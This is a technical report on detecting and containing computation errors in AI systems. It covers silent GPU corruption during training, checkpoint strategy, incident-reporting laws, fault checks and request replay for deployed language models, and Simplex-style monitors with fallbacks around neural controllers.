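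When a job hangs, ByteRobust compares what each process was doing when the job stopped and identifies the group whose processes differ from the rest. It deliberately removes the whole group, typically eight machines, although only one or two are faulty. This is sensible because a minute of waiting on 9,600 GPUs wastes 160 GPU-hours, as much as leaving seven healthy eight-GPU machines idle for nearly three hours. In one case, the system removed six machines and training resumed while engineers tested them. After several days, the engineers found that two had defective GPU cores.

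Diagnostics can cause problems of their own. At ByteDance, NVIDIA's diagnostic tool once removed a limit that engineers had set on GPU clock frequency, and the GPUs then ran more slowly. Even so, ByteRobust kept a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs doing useful training up to 97% of the time.

### How often to save the model

After removing a machine, the operator restarts training from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer's state. Frequent saves take up time, but they reduce the amount of work that must be redone after a failure.

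Let C be the time a save takes, M the average time between failures, and T the interval between saves. Saving uses a fraction C/T of the time. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval and wastes T/2 of work, so failures use a fraction T/(2M). The total,

C/T + T/(2M),

is smallest when its derivative, −C/T² + 1/(2M), is zero, which gives

T = √(2CM).

John Young published this formula in 1974. If each save takes 60 seconds and a failure occurs every three hours (10,800 seconds), the best interval T is √(2 × 60 × 10,800) ≈ 1,138 seconds, or about 19 minutes. Saving and repeated work then each take about 5.3% of the time. Restarting takes additional time but doesn't affect the best interval.

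Quicker saves reduce both losses. ByteRobust copies each GPU's data to its own server's main memory and to another server while training continues, so a save delays training by at most 0.04 seconds. The formula would then give an interval of about 29 seconds between saves. ByteRobust saves at every step, which slows training by less than 0.9%. It places the second copy outside the group of machines it might remove together, so that removing the group does not destroy both copies.

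### When the saved copy is already wrong

Young's formula assumes that the operator notices a failure immediately. Silent corruption may go unnoticed through many checkpoints, and every checkpoint saved after the first harmful error contains its effects.

A system that checks the arithmetic in only a sample of calculations can miss some errors before it catches one. AEGIS usually responds by restarting from the previous checkpoint, which removes the effects of the error it caught but possibly not those of earlier ones.

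The operator therefore needs checkpoints from before the likely start of the problem. In the 32,000-GPU job described earlier, engineers took up to several days to trace silent corruption. Covering three days at 19-minute intervals takes 228 checkpoints, or about 1.3 petabytes for a model with 400 billion parameters at a typical 14 bytes per parameter. Keeping copies at roughly doubling ages (one interval, two, four and so on) reduces the number to nine, but the operator may have to go back about twice as far as necessary. ByteRobust's very frequent saves help after a crash, but a system that keeps only the latest few steps can lose its last good copy within a minute of an error.

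A file checksum detects damage to a saved checkpoint in storage, but it will still match if the weights were already wrong when they were saved. Simple tests include looking for NaN values, comparing the copies of the model, and measuring the loss on a fixed piece of text, but all of them miss small errors that entered through the averaged gradient. The thorough test repeats the training from an older, trusted checkpoint on other machines and compares the results bit for bit, but this takes as much computation as the original training.

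If a quick and reliable test existed, the operator would need few verified checkpoints. Suppose the test takes time V and runs just before a save. A silent error then wastes the entire interval, because the system finds it only at the end. The total loss is (V + C)/T + T/M, and the best interval is

T = √((V + C)M).

At ByteDance's rate, 10,000 GPUs have a silent incident about every 8.1 days. If the test and the save each took a minute, a verified checkpoint every two and a half hours would be enough. Ordinary checkpoints could continue every 19 minutes to deal with crashes. However, nobody has shown that a one-minute test can find all the corruption that matters.

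Rolling back isn't always worthwhile either. Discarding three days of work on 10,000 GPUs means losing 720,000 GPU-hours, and most of the models that Amazon's researchers trained on faulty servers were about as accurate as normal. If the errors were small and the model does well on a broad set of tests, an operator could reasonably remove the faulty GPU and continue training. The operator should then record which checkpoints might contain errors, in case a problem appears later.

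### Spare accelerators at Meta

Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio has hundreds of thousands of GPUs, joined in groups of 72 by NVIDIA's fast links. A single failed GPU could interrupt training across its whole group, so Meta keeps 64 of the 72 active and eight in reserve, according to ServerNews, which cites the company's October 2026 account. When an active GPU fails, a spare replaces it. The job still stops and returns to a checkpoint, but it restarts sooner.

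Early in the deployment, the cluster had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 accelerators. A year later it had about 11, and Meta's target is two. An interruption means almost anything that forces the job back to a checkpoint, so broken chips didn't cause all 1,000. Better monitoring of the links between GPUs, and stress tests that found weak links before the machines entered service, are more likely causes of the drop than spares, which shorten interruptions but don't prevent them.

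*Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), Meta's own account, gives an average of about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions while training the Muse Wonder models, and more than 54,000 after later fixes. Since 8,000 GPUs accumulate 192,000 GPU-hours a day, they would have about 4.1 interruptions a day at the first rate and 3.6 at the second. Both are well below 11, though the figures may cover different periods or types of job.

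Eight spares in 72 is 11% of the hardware, while ByteRobust keeps four spare machines for a job on 1,024, or 0.4%. It keeps enough spares to cover failures on 99% of days, and its published numbers fit a failure rate of about 0.12% per machine per day. Any of its spares can replace any failed machine, whereas a spare at Meta has to be in the same linked group as the GPU it replaces. Another likely reason for the difference is that training software can divide 64 GPUs evenly in many ways, but not 71.

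Meta also limits the effect of a failure to one copy of the model. According to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*, the system can isolate an affected copy and restart it on other hardware, while the other copies repeat the interrupted step and carry on. This works for failures that the system detects, but a silent error spreads to every copy through the averaging step. A lower number of interruptions is therefore weak evidence of how often the chips miscompute.

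### What operators, chip makers and customers need to know

The people running a job need to know which calculation failed, on which device and when. AEGIS includes all three in its reports. They also need a history of each device, because a GPU that has passed a test after two confirmed errors is a greater risk than one with a clean record.

The chip's vendor needs enough detail to reproduce the error. Vendors often failed to reproduce errors in the chips that Google returned. An operator can help by sending the failing inputs, the wrong and correct bits, and the temperature and clock speed along with the chip. But the inputs may contain confidential model weights or user data, so the operator may have to construct an artificial example that triggers the same error.

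Customers who rent GPUs usually know less about the hardware than the operator does. In *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, Hoffman and Smith (2026) draw on two years of managing rented fleets for NVIDIA to describe differences in hardware and "invisible" conditions within capacity that cloud providers market as uniform. In *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs*, Google's Vasudev and Pichika (2026) write that clouds have long measured reliability per machine, although a large training job depends on the whole cluster. If 1,250 servers were each available 99.9% of the time and failed independently, all of them would be available at once only 29% of the time.

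Availability also leaves out silent corruption, because a server that returns wrong numbers still counts as available. If a provider later confirms that a server was defective, the customers who used it need to know when they did, so they can decide which checkpoints or results to recheck.

Shared reporting would help most with rare defects, which a single operator may see only once or twice. The Open Compute Project has a common format for diagnostic results, called OCP Diag. A test program using it records the hardware it tested, its measurements and a diagnosis of pass, fail or unknown in a form that other companies' software can read. The format doesn't require companies to share their results. Companies also count different things, as the incompatible figures for diagnostic coverage at ByteDance show, so comparable rates would require agreed definitions and test conditions.

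### Which malfunctions the law covers

None of the three main laws on AI incidents treats hardware faults as a separate category. What matters is mostly the harm that results.

| Law | What developers or providers must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Incidents or malfunctions that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
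| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The EU set August 2026 as the start date for the AI Act's high-risk rules, then agreed in 2026 to postpone them. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a "malfunctioning" of an AI system, whatever the cause. If a faulty GPU made a medical system give a wrong result and a patient died, the provider would have to report it. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions redundancy as one way to achieve this.

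Its logging rule requires high-risk systems to automatically record events that help identify risks. The rule doesn't mention memory errors or checksum alarms. A provider could argue that it doesn't cover routine hardware logs, but without those logs the provider would struggle to tell whether a chip had caused a harmful answer.

SB 53 has a narrower definition. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, certain cases of deception by a model, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by unauthorised access or changes to its weights. A chip fault would count only if it led to one of these outcomes. A Rowhammer attack that changed the weights and caused an injury could qualify, but an accidental bit flip with the same effect might not. The RAISE Act largely follows SB 53 but sets a shorter reporting deadline.

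ByteDance would probably not have to report its 18 incidents of silent corruption under any of these laws, because nobody was hurt and no critical infrastructure failed. Regulators will therefore learn little from incident reports about how often accelerators miscompute. Requiring operators to report every corrupted calculation would produce many reports of harmless errors. Periodic totals of confirmed faulty chips, with the hours and checks they are based on, would be more informative and take operators less work.

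## Checking that a model in service is computed correctly

Operators see fewer signs of computation errors when serving a model than when training one. They can't track the loss, because the right answers to users' questions aren't known in advance. There is also no backward pass to repeat earlier work, so fingerprint checks like those in SpareTrain and AEGIS have no second result to compare. If an error produces a wrong answer, the user who receives it will usually assume the model made an ordinary mistake.

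*FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) injected errors into language models while they answered questions. In an example from the paper's slides, a passage says that Victoria, Australia, has 1,548 public schools and 63,519 full-time teachers. When asked for the number of teachers, the model normally answered 63,519, but with an injected error it answered 1548. Nothing about the wrong answer suggests a hardware fault, because it reads well and the number comes from the passage.

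A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and stores the resulting keys and values in a cache. It then generates one token at a time using the cache and the tokens so far. An error can therefore last, either because a wrong token becomes part of the input for every later token or because a wrong value stays in the cache until the answer is finished.

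### Keeping values within their normal range

Range restriction records how large a layer's values normally get and limits anything larger. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, developed a version called Ranger for networks that process images. They ran 20% of the training data through each network and recorded the smallest and largest outputs of every activation layer, which applies a simple nonlinear function to each value. In service, Ranger replaces any value outside these bounds with the nearest bound.

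Ranger also applies an activation layer's bounds to some of the operations that follow it, such as pooling, which can't make values larger. In an example from the paper, a fault in a pooling step turns a 2 into 1,026. The activation layer before that step has an upper bound of 10, and the one after it has an upper bound of 1,000. Checking the pooling step reduces the faulty value to 10, while checking only the next activation layer would reduce it to 1,000.

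On six image classifiers, Ranger reduced the share of injected bit flips that changed the answer from 14.92% to 0.44%. On two networks that steer cars, the share fell from 23.76% to 2.49%. Chen and colleagues report an overhead of 0.53%, counted in arithmetic operations. The running time they measured rose by 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds.

Language models are harder to protect this way because users can ask about anything, so no dataset represents all normal inputs. Recording bounds from 20% of a training set also took up to 217.5 hours on an A100 GPU. When Sun and colleagues used bounds recorded on other datasets, 1.09–1.81% of previously correct answers became wrong even with no hardware fault. This does more harm than good, because clipping affects every request and hardware errors affect very few.

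FT2 sets its bounds from each request. It records the range of each protected layer's output while the model generates the first token, then doubles that range and uses it as the bounds for all later tokens. Without the doubling, FT2 clipped so many normal values that protection made the results worse. It also replaces NaN values with zero. To save time, it protects only layers whose output reaches the next matrix multiplication without first passing through a scaling step or an activation function.

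Sun and colleagues tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.6 billion parameters on two sets of reading questions and one set of maths problems. They chose 50 questions that the models normally answered correctly and injected 500 faults per question. Each fault flipped one random bit, two random bits or one exponent bit. An answer counted as corrupted only if its meaning was wrong. The team injected more than 11 million faults in total, including those in the preliminary experiments.

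FT2 reduced the rate of corrupted answers by 92.92% on average, to 0.25%. It added 3.42% to running time on average and 8.91% in the worst case. The FT2 paper's own implementation of Ranger left 2.83% of answers corrupted, mainly because Ranger doesn't protect the matrix multiplications that matter most in a language model.

This example shows what such a check can and can't stop. Suppose a layer's outputs lie between −3 and 4 during the first token, so the doubled bounds are −6 and 8. Two of its later outputs should be 0.0167 and 3. The next layer multiplies each by 0.5 and adds the results.

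| Error | Values before the check | Values after the check | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0167 and 3 | 0.0167 and 3 | 1.51 |
| Top exponent bit of the first value flips (float16) | 1,096 and 3 | 8 and 3 | 5.5 |
| Sign of the second value flips | 0.0167 and −3 | 0.0167 and −3 | −1.49 |
| Second value becomes zero | 0.0167 and 0 | 0.0167 and 0 | 0.01 |

Clipping keeps the sum from reaching 549.5, but the result is still wrong by about 4. The other two errors pass the check because −3 and 0 are normal values for this layer.

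FT2 misses values corrupted to zero. These made up about half of the corrupted values in the simulations by Tung and colleagues, so FT2 would probably prevent much less than 92.92% of the corruption from a defective GPU. Sun and colleagues also assume at most one error per answer. A defective GPU may corrupt the first token too, in which case FT2 would set its bounds from wrong values.

As with other automatic repairs, an operator should count the clipped values on each device. On one of the networks tested with Ranger, values went out of bounds without a fault in only 5 of 50,000 cases. Repeated clipping on one GPU would therefore be a good reason to test it.

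### How fragile the first token is

FT2 leaves the first token without range limits, on the grounds that errors there rarely matter. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, found the opposite for some tasks. They injected faults into three models at different stages of 13 tasks. These are results for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini with one faulty calculation per answer:

| Task | Accuracy without faults | Fault during the rest of prefill | Fault during the first token | Fault during a later token |
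|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 84.00% | 82.71% | 79.35% | 84.00% |
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 83.03% | 82.92% | 82.90% | 82.91% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.27% | 52.44% | 50.00% | 53.82% |

The first token is the answer to a yes-or-no question, but it is often an unimportant word in a maths problem, where the model writes out its reasoning first. FT2's tests used answers of 60 or 180 tokens, which explains most of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues also point out that the first token took less than 9% of the running time. That share would be larger if the model read a long document and gave a one-word answer.

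Huang and colleagues propose generating the first token twice from the same cache and starting again if the two differ. In their tests, this caught 82.20% of harmful faults in prefill and the first token, and lengthened the wait for the first token by 3.37%. Most of the missed faults had corrupted the cache, which both attempts use. Like other checks that repeat a computation on the same chip, this one can also miss a permanent defect.

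Later tokens still need protection. In one maths problem, faults at most of the steps did no harm, but faults at two steps reduced accuracy by up to 10%. Huang and colleagues suggest that those two steps produce the numbers used in the calculation.

### Distributions and vulnerable parameters

Dr. DNA, one of two ideas from 2024 that address weaknesses of simple range limits, compares the distribution of a network's activations with their usual distribution. This can reveal errors that leave every value within its usual range, for example when half of a layer's outputs become zero. Dr. DNA was tested on ten networks for vision tasks.

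A simpler check had already worked well on such networks. *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (2023) describes a monitor that tracks one quantile, such as the median, in each of two layers. The monitor detected up to about 98% of harmful errors, and up to about 96% of its alarms were correct. Overhead was mostly between 0.3% and 1.6%. The share of correct alarms would be far lower in a data centre, because real errors are rare.

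Meta's parameter vulnerability factor is the probability that corrupting a given parameter makes the model's output wrong. Engineers estimate it by injecting faults and use it to decide which parameters to protect. *PVF* (2024) applies the measure to a recommendation model, an image classifier and a text classifier, and suggests storing the most vulnerable parameters in better-protected hardware.

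Huang and colleagues have since made similar measurements on language models. Errors did the most harm in the last three or four layers and, within a layer, in the multiplication that shrinks a long vector back to the model's normal width. Sensitivity could also change abruptly from one layer to the next. Corrupting one layer's cache left accuracy at 82.5%, but corrupting the next layer's reduced it to 73.3%. They estimated that putting checksums on only the more sensitive kinds of multiplication, about 31% of the total, could prevent 80–90% of the accuracy loss.

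These rankings come from random bit flips, so they don't show which parts a defective chip is most likely to corrupt.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

A service can also compute a model wrongly when its chips work correctly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail three software and configuration faults that made its Claude models give worse answers.

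| Fault | Dates in 2025 | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | From 5 August; Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, which reached all platforms by 18 September | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for prompts of up to a million tokens |
| Misconfigured TPU servers | 25 August to 2 September | Very unlikely tokens got a high probability, which put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and syntax errors into code |
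| Compiler bug | From 25 or 26 August; rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | The most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list of choices |

The routing error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers made the error much more frequent, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had much worse service than others.

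The compiler bug had a longer history. A model computes a probability for each possible next token and picks at random from the more likely ones. On Google's TPUs, Anthropic's software computed the probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler converted some later steps to float32, so the steps could produce different results for which token was most likely. For instance, bfloat16 rounds 0.4004 down to about 0.40039. If one step uses 0.4004 as a cut-off and another compares the rounded value with it, the most likely token falls below the cut-off set from its own probability.

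Anthropic noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 it fixed the underlying precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

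None of these faults required a broken chip. Checksums on matrix multiplication would have missed at least the routing error and the compiler bug, because the multiplications were correct in both cases.

Anthropic's existing checks were benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers, and trial releases to small groups. The company says its evaluations were too noisy and didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults had different symptoms on different platforms, so user complaints didn't point to one cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers didn't immediately connect them to that day's routing change.

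Some arithmetic shows why a benchmark could easily miss the first weeks of the routing error. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of questions right, and half of its correct answers become wrong when a request goes to the wrong server. With 0.8% of requests affected, accuracy falls by

0.008 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.0032,

or about a third of a percentage point. With two independent runs of n questions each, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n). For a drop of 0.0032 to be twice that error, each run would need about 125,000 questions.

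Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log on its status page, lists the problem as resolved on 17 September. The company switched to an exact method for finding the most likely tokens and accepted a small loss of speed. It added a test for unexpected characters to its release process, developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run evaluations continuously on production systems. It also promised better tools for investigating user complaints without giving up privacy. The character test is a fixed check that takes little compute, but it would not have caught a missing token if the replacement was ordinary English.

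### Replaying requests on a trusted reference

Replaying a served request on a trusted copy of the model avoids much of the noise in a benchmark, because both systems process the same text. If the hardware and software are deterministic and identical, the results must match exactly. Otherwise, rounding differences can change a token, so the comparison needs a tolerance.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed such a test for services that choose tokens at random. Many of these services give each token i the score

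ℓᵢ + T gᵢ,

and pick the token with the highest score. Here ℓᵢ is the model's own score for the token, T is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is, and gᵢ is random noise. A reference that starts from the same random seed gets the same noise, so it should nearly always pick the same token. The test measures how far the served token's score is below the highest score on the reference.

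Suppose T is 1 and the reference gives "Canberra" a model score of 5.00 and noise of 0.10, for a total of 5.10. "Sydney" gets a score of 4.30 and noise of 0.79, for a total of 5.09. If the service returned "Sydney", rounding could explain it, because the totals differ by only 0.01. If the total for "Sydney" were 2.09 instead, the gap would be 3.01, and rounding would be a very unlikely cause.

The reference processes the prompt and the served answer together in one pass, rather than generating the answer again. This often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as generation, so replaying 1% of requests would add very roughly 0.2–0.3% to the computing bill.

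Karvonen and colleagues tested three models, with about a million output tokens for each of nine configurations. More than 98% of tokens usually matched on correct systems. For two models with about 8 billion parameters, the test could tell correct from faulty systems almost perfectly, at a false alarm rate of 1%, after these numbers of tokens:

- 100–500 for large deviations, such as a wrong random seed or weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16;
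- 1,000–5,000 for a cache stored in 8 bits.

Results were worse for a model with 30 billion parameters that ran on a mixture of A100 and H200 GPUs, because differences between healthy systems were large enough to hide small faults. The standard version of the test could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a simulated bug that chose at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. When the reference used the same type of GPU and the same software as the service, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the smallest faults.

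Averaging the gaps works best for faults that affect every request. Anthropic's routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests, so an average over all requests would weaken its signal 125-fold. Scoring each request separately avoids this. Replaying 373 random requests gives a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. But that sample would contain only about three affected requests on average, and a 1% false alarm rate would add nearly four false alarms. Grouping alarms by server would help, since the misrouted requests all went to one type of server.

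An isolated hardware error is even harder to find. The reference processes the text that the service produced, including any wrong token, so its predictions usually match the later tokens. A gap of 10 on one token raises the average over a 300-token answer by only 0.03. Karvonen and colleagues also cap extreme gaps, and found that a higher cap works better for rare bugs. An operator looking for defective chips should therefore record the largest gaps as well as the average.

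Comparing activations takes far fewer tokens. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes a record of a model's last activations that takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. For 100,000 requests of 4,096 tokens each, that is about 3.3 gigabytes, compared with 6.7 terabytes for the full activations of a 70-billion-parameter model. Karvonen and colleagues use random projections to reduce the size by a further 25–75%, and their method detected 4-bit weights from only two tokens. These records don't cover the final choice of token, so they would not have revealed Anthropic's compiler bug.

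Sampled replays usually find a fault after users have received some wrong answers. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a way to check every token before users receive it. The system generates 32–64 tokens quickly, replays them in a pass with a fixed order of additions, and releases them only if they match. After a mismatch, it resumes from the last verified token. The method is meant to make answers reproducible, but the comparison should also catch a transient hardware error that changes a token. Rounding also causes mismatches, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of a faulty chip.

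A reference that matches the service exactly may have the same bugs. The faulty code behind Anthropic's compiler bug gave correct results on CPUs, so a reference on another platform could have exposed it. An operator with several platforms could run most replays on a matching system and the rest on a different one.

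## Putting a rule-based monitor and a fallback around a learned component

A neural network can overlook a parked lorry even when the chip runs it correctly, and replaying the request on a second chip can't reveal that mistake. One remedy is to leave the network unverified and build a simpler system around it that people can verify.

Testing alone can't justify trusting the network in the most critical uses. In commercial aviation, a failure that would breach the strictest safety limits must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022). Showing this by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

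### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, developed the Simplex architecture for control systems whose main program is too complex to verify. It has four parts:

- a high-performance controller, such as a neural network, which nobody has verified;
- a simple fallback controller, which engineers have verified;
- a monitor, which checks whether the system is close to danger;
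- a switch, which passes on the commands of one controller or the other.

The high-performance controller normally runs the system. When the monitor detects that a safety limit is near, the switch transfers control to the fallback. Engineers call this run-time assurance, a term that also covers designs that adjust an unsafe command instead of replacing it.

The monitor doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can retrain or replace a network without verifying the monitor again. The monitor's task is also easier than the network's, because checking that a car can still stop is much simpler than driving it well. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

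### When to switch

A monitor that intervenes only after a limit is broken is usually too late. Suppose a car must stay at least 2 metres from any obstacle, and the monitor applies the brakes when the distance falls below that. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car covers 2 metres in 0.1 seconds, so if the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, it hits the obstacle at full speed.

The monitor must therefore switch while the fallback can still keep the car safe. Let v be the speed, t the delay before braking begins, and a the deceleration. The car travels vt during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking, so the fallback can stop in time only if the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

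d ≥ vt + v²/(2a).

For v = 20 m/s, t = 0.2 s and a = 6 m/s², this gives

20 × 0.2 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 4 + 33.3 ≈ 37.3 metres.

The delay has to cover everything that happens before the car slows down, including the wait for the monitor's next check. The formula assumes a constant speed during the delay. If the network is accelerating the car at 3 m/s² when the monitor intervenes, the speed reaches 20.6 m/s before the brakes act, and the car needs about 39.4 metres to stop. The monitor has to allow for the worst command the network could give during the delay.

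Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between states that break no limit now and states from which the fallback can avoid ever breaking one. A car 20 metres from a wall at 20 m/s has not hit anything yet, but the fallback can no longer prevent a crash. Their switching algorithm predicts where the system would be after the main controller's next command. If the fallback could still keep the system safe from there, the command goes through. Otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately, from a state that passed the previous check. If the system starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe, and the model of the system is accurate, it stays safe whatever the main controller does.

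One formula can describe the safe states for a car approaching a wall, but not for an aircraft among mountains. The aircraft's monitor therefore simulates the fallback manoeuvre from the current position and checks whether the path stays clear. This method handles complicated surroundings, but a longer simulation is more sensitive to errors in its model and in the sensors.

The system also needs a rule for returning control to the network. If the network regained control as soon as the car was just outside its stopping distance, the car might alternate between braking and accelerating. Designers can prevent this by requiring a larger margin, a fixed waiting time, or a person's approval before the switch.

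### What a wrong distance does to the guarantee

Suppose the distance comes from a learned sensor that reads 10 metres too high. The monitor switches when the reading is 37.3 metres, but the obstacle is really 27.3 metres away. After the 0.2-second delay, 23.3 metres remain for braking, and the speed at impact is

√(20² − 2 × 6 × 23.3) ≈ 11 m/s, or about 39 km/h.

The rule and the brakes both worked as designed. If engineers can prove that the sensor never reads more than 2 metres too high, they can restore the guarantee by switching at 39.3 metres. A neural network may almost always be accurate to within a metre but occasionally miss an obstacle altogether. No margin can compensate for a missed obstacle, because the monitor has no distance to compare with the threshold.

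The fallback's assumptions matter just as much. On a wet road where the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s², it needs 54 metres to stop. Switching to the fallback at 37.3 metres would then end in a collision at about 11.5 m/s.

### A fielded example: Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has flown on US Air Force F-16s since 2014. It predicts the path the jet would follow if a recovery began now and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes within a safety buffer of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

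In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS took over and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The main controller here is a human pilot, so the record is evidence for the architecture, not for its use with neural networks. Much of the evidence should still carry over to a network, because the monitor checks only the aircraft's state. But pilots nearly always avoid the ground without help. A badly trained network might approach the limit far more often, and each approach could expose a remaining weakness in the monitor.

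The system's designers ranked three requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Not interfering ranks above preventing collisions because pilots can turn the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably make pilots do so. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the designers decided what counted as a needless activation using a 1995 study, in which pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the designers concluded that a recovery would not bother pilots if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

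Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) gives 10 aircraft and 11 pilots in an account whose latest save was in July 2020. The totals probably differ because of their dates. It can also be hard to decide what counts as a save. EurAsian Times reports that the Air Force Safety Center attributes three F-22 saves to similar software, while Lockheed Martin attributes only one.

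These are strong results for a fixed rule, but a count of saves doesn't show what share of dangerous dives the system stops. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions. Checking that estimate would require the number of crashes in equipped aircraft and the number of needless activations. The US Navy evidently finds the record convincing, since it will start installing the system on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

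ASTM International has turned the Simplex idea into an aircraft standard, F3269, which it first wrote for drones. Hobbs and colleagues describe the standard as a way to certify an advanced controller that couldn't meet existing rules. Developers put most of the verification effort into the monitor, the switching logic and the fallback. A later version also allows designs that adjust commands instead of switching.

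The standard's design can include several fallbacks, such as separate ones for terrain, other aircraft and no-fly zones. These can conflict. A drone that climbs to avoid a hill might enter forbidden airspace, so the switching logic needs an order of priority, which engineers also have to verify.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two small systems with neural networks as the main controllers. Both run the network and the safety functions on one board, in isolated virtual machines managed by a hypervisor. A crash or cyberattack on the network's side should therefore leave the monitor and fallback working.

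The first system balances a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. The fallback is a standard linear controller, and the engineers calculated a region of angles and speeds from which it can recover. The monitor computes xᵀPx, where x is the list of angles and speeds and the matrix P defines the region's shape. The result is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region. The fallback takes over at 1 and keeps control until the value falls below 0.1. The monitor also switches to the fallback if the network's commands stop arriving on time.

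When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network began to lose control of it and the fallback restored its balance. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires the monitor to predict the next state, as in the algorithm above. They left this step out because computing time was short and the calculated region was conservative. A bad command could in principle take the pendulum past the point of recovery between two checks, though they never saw this happen.

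The second system is a four-wheeled rover that drives along a corridor. Its monitor uses distances from a laser scanner (LiDAR), with no learned processing. As the rover nears an obstacle, the monitor limits its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops it until a person approves a restart. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the limits kept the rover slow near the walls, and it finished the course.

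The side zones have a weaker justification. The researchers kept them small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. They argue that this is safe because the network can't command more than 1 m/s. Part of the safety case therefore depends on the network, which the design treats as untrustworthy, and their own simulated attack raised the command to 2 m/s. Both systems are useful demonstrations, but a handful of runs is too few to establish a failure rate.

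### FAME: a rule for a pedestrian detector

A monitor can also check what a network perceives. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, present FAME, which turns written requirements into monitoring programs. Engineers write each requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measurements must behave over time. For example,

G((distance < 30 and pedestrian) → F[0, 0.1](confidence > 0.8))

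means that whenever a pedestrian is within 30 metres, the detector's confidence must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds. G stands for "always" and F for "at some point in this interval". Software then converts the formula into a program that checks each new camera frame.

One such rule, tested in a driving simulator with the widely used object detector YOLOv4, required the detector to recognise any pedestrian within 30 metres, with a confidence above 0.8, in at least 90% of frames. The detector broke the rule in 31 of 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, and the monitor caught 29 of the 31. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios and used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector.

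With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 99%. All 31 failures also violated the rule the monitor checks, so the result doesn't show how many dangerous situations the rule covers. In one of the 29 detected failures, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian on the pavement and the detector's confidence dipped for three frames. Braking in response might well have been unnecessary. Yang and Wang give no false-alarm figure for the difficult scenarios, and they didn't test whether a fallback would have prevented an accident.

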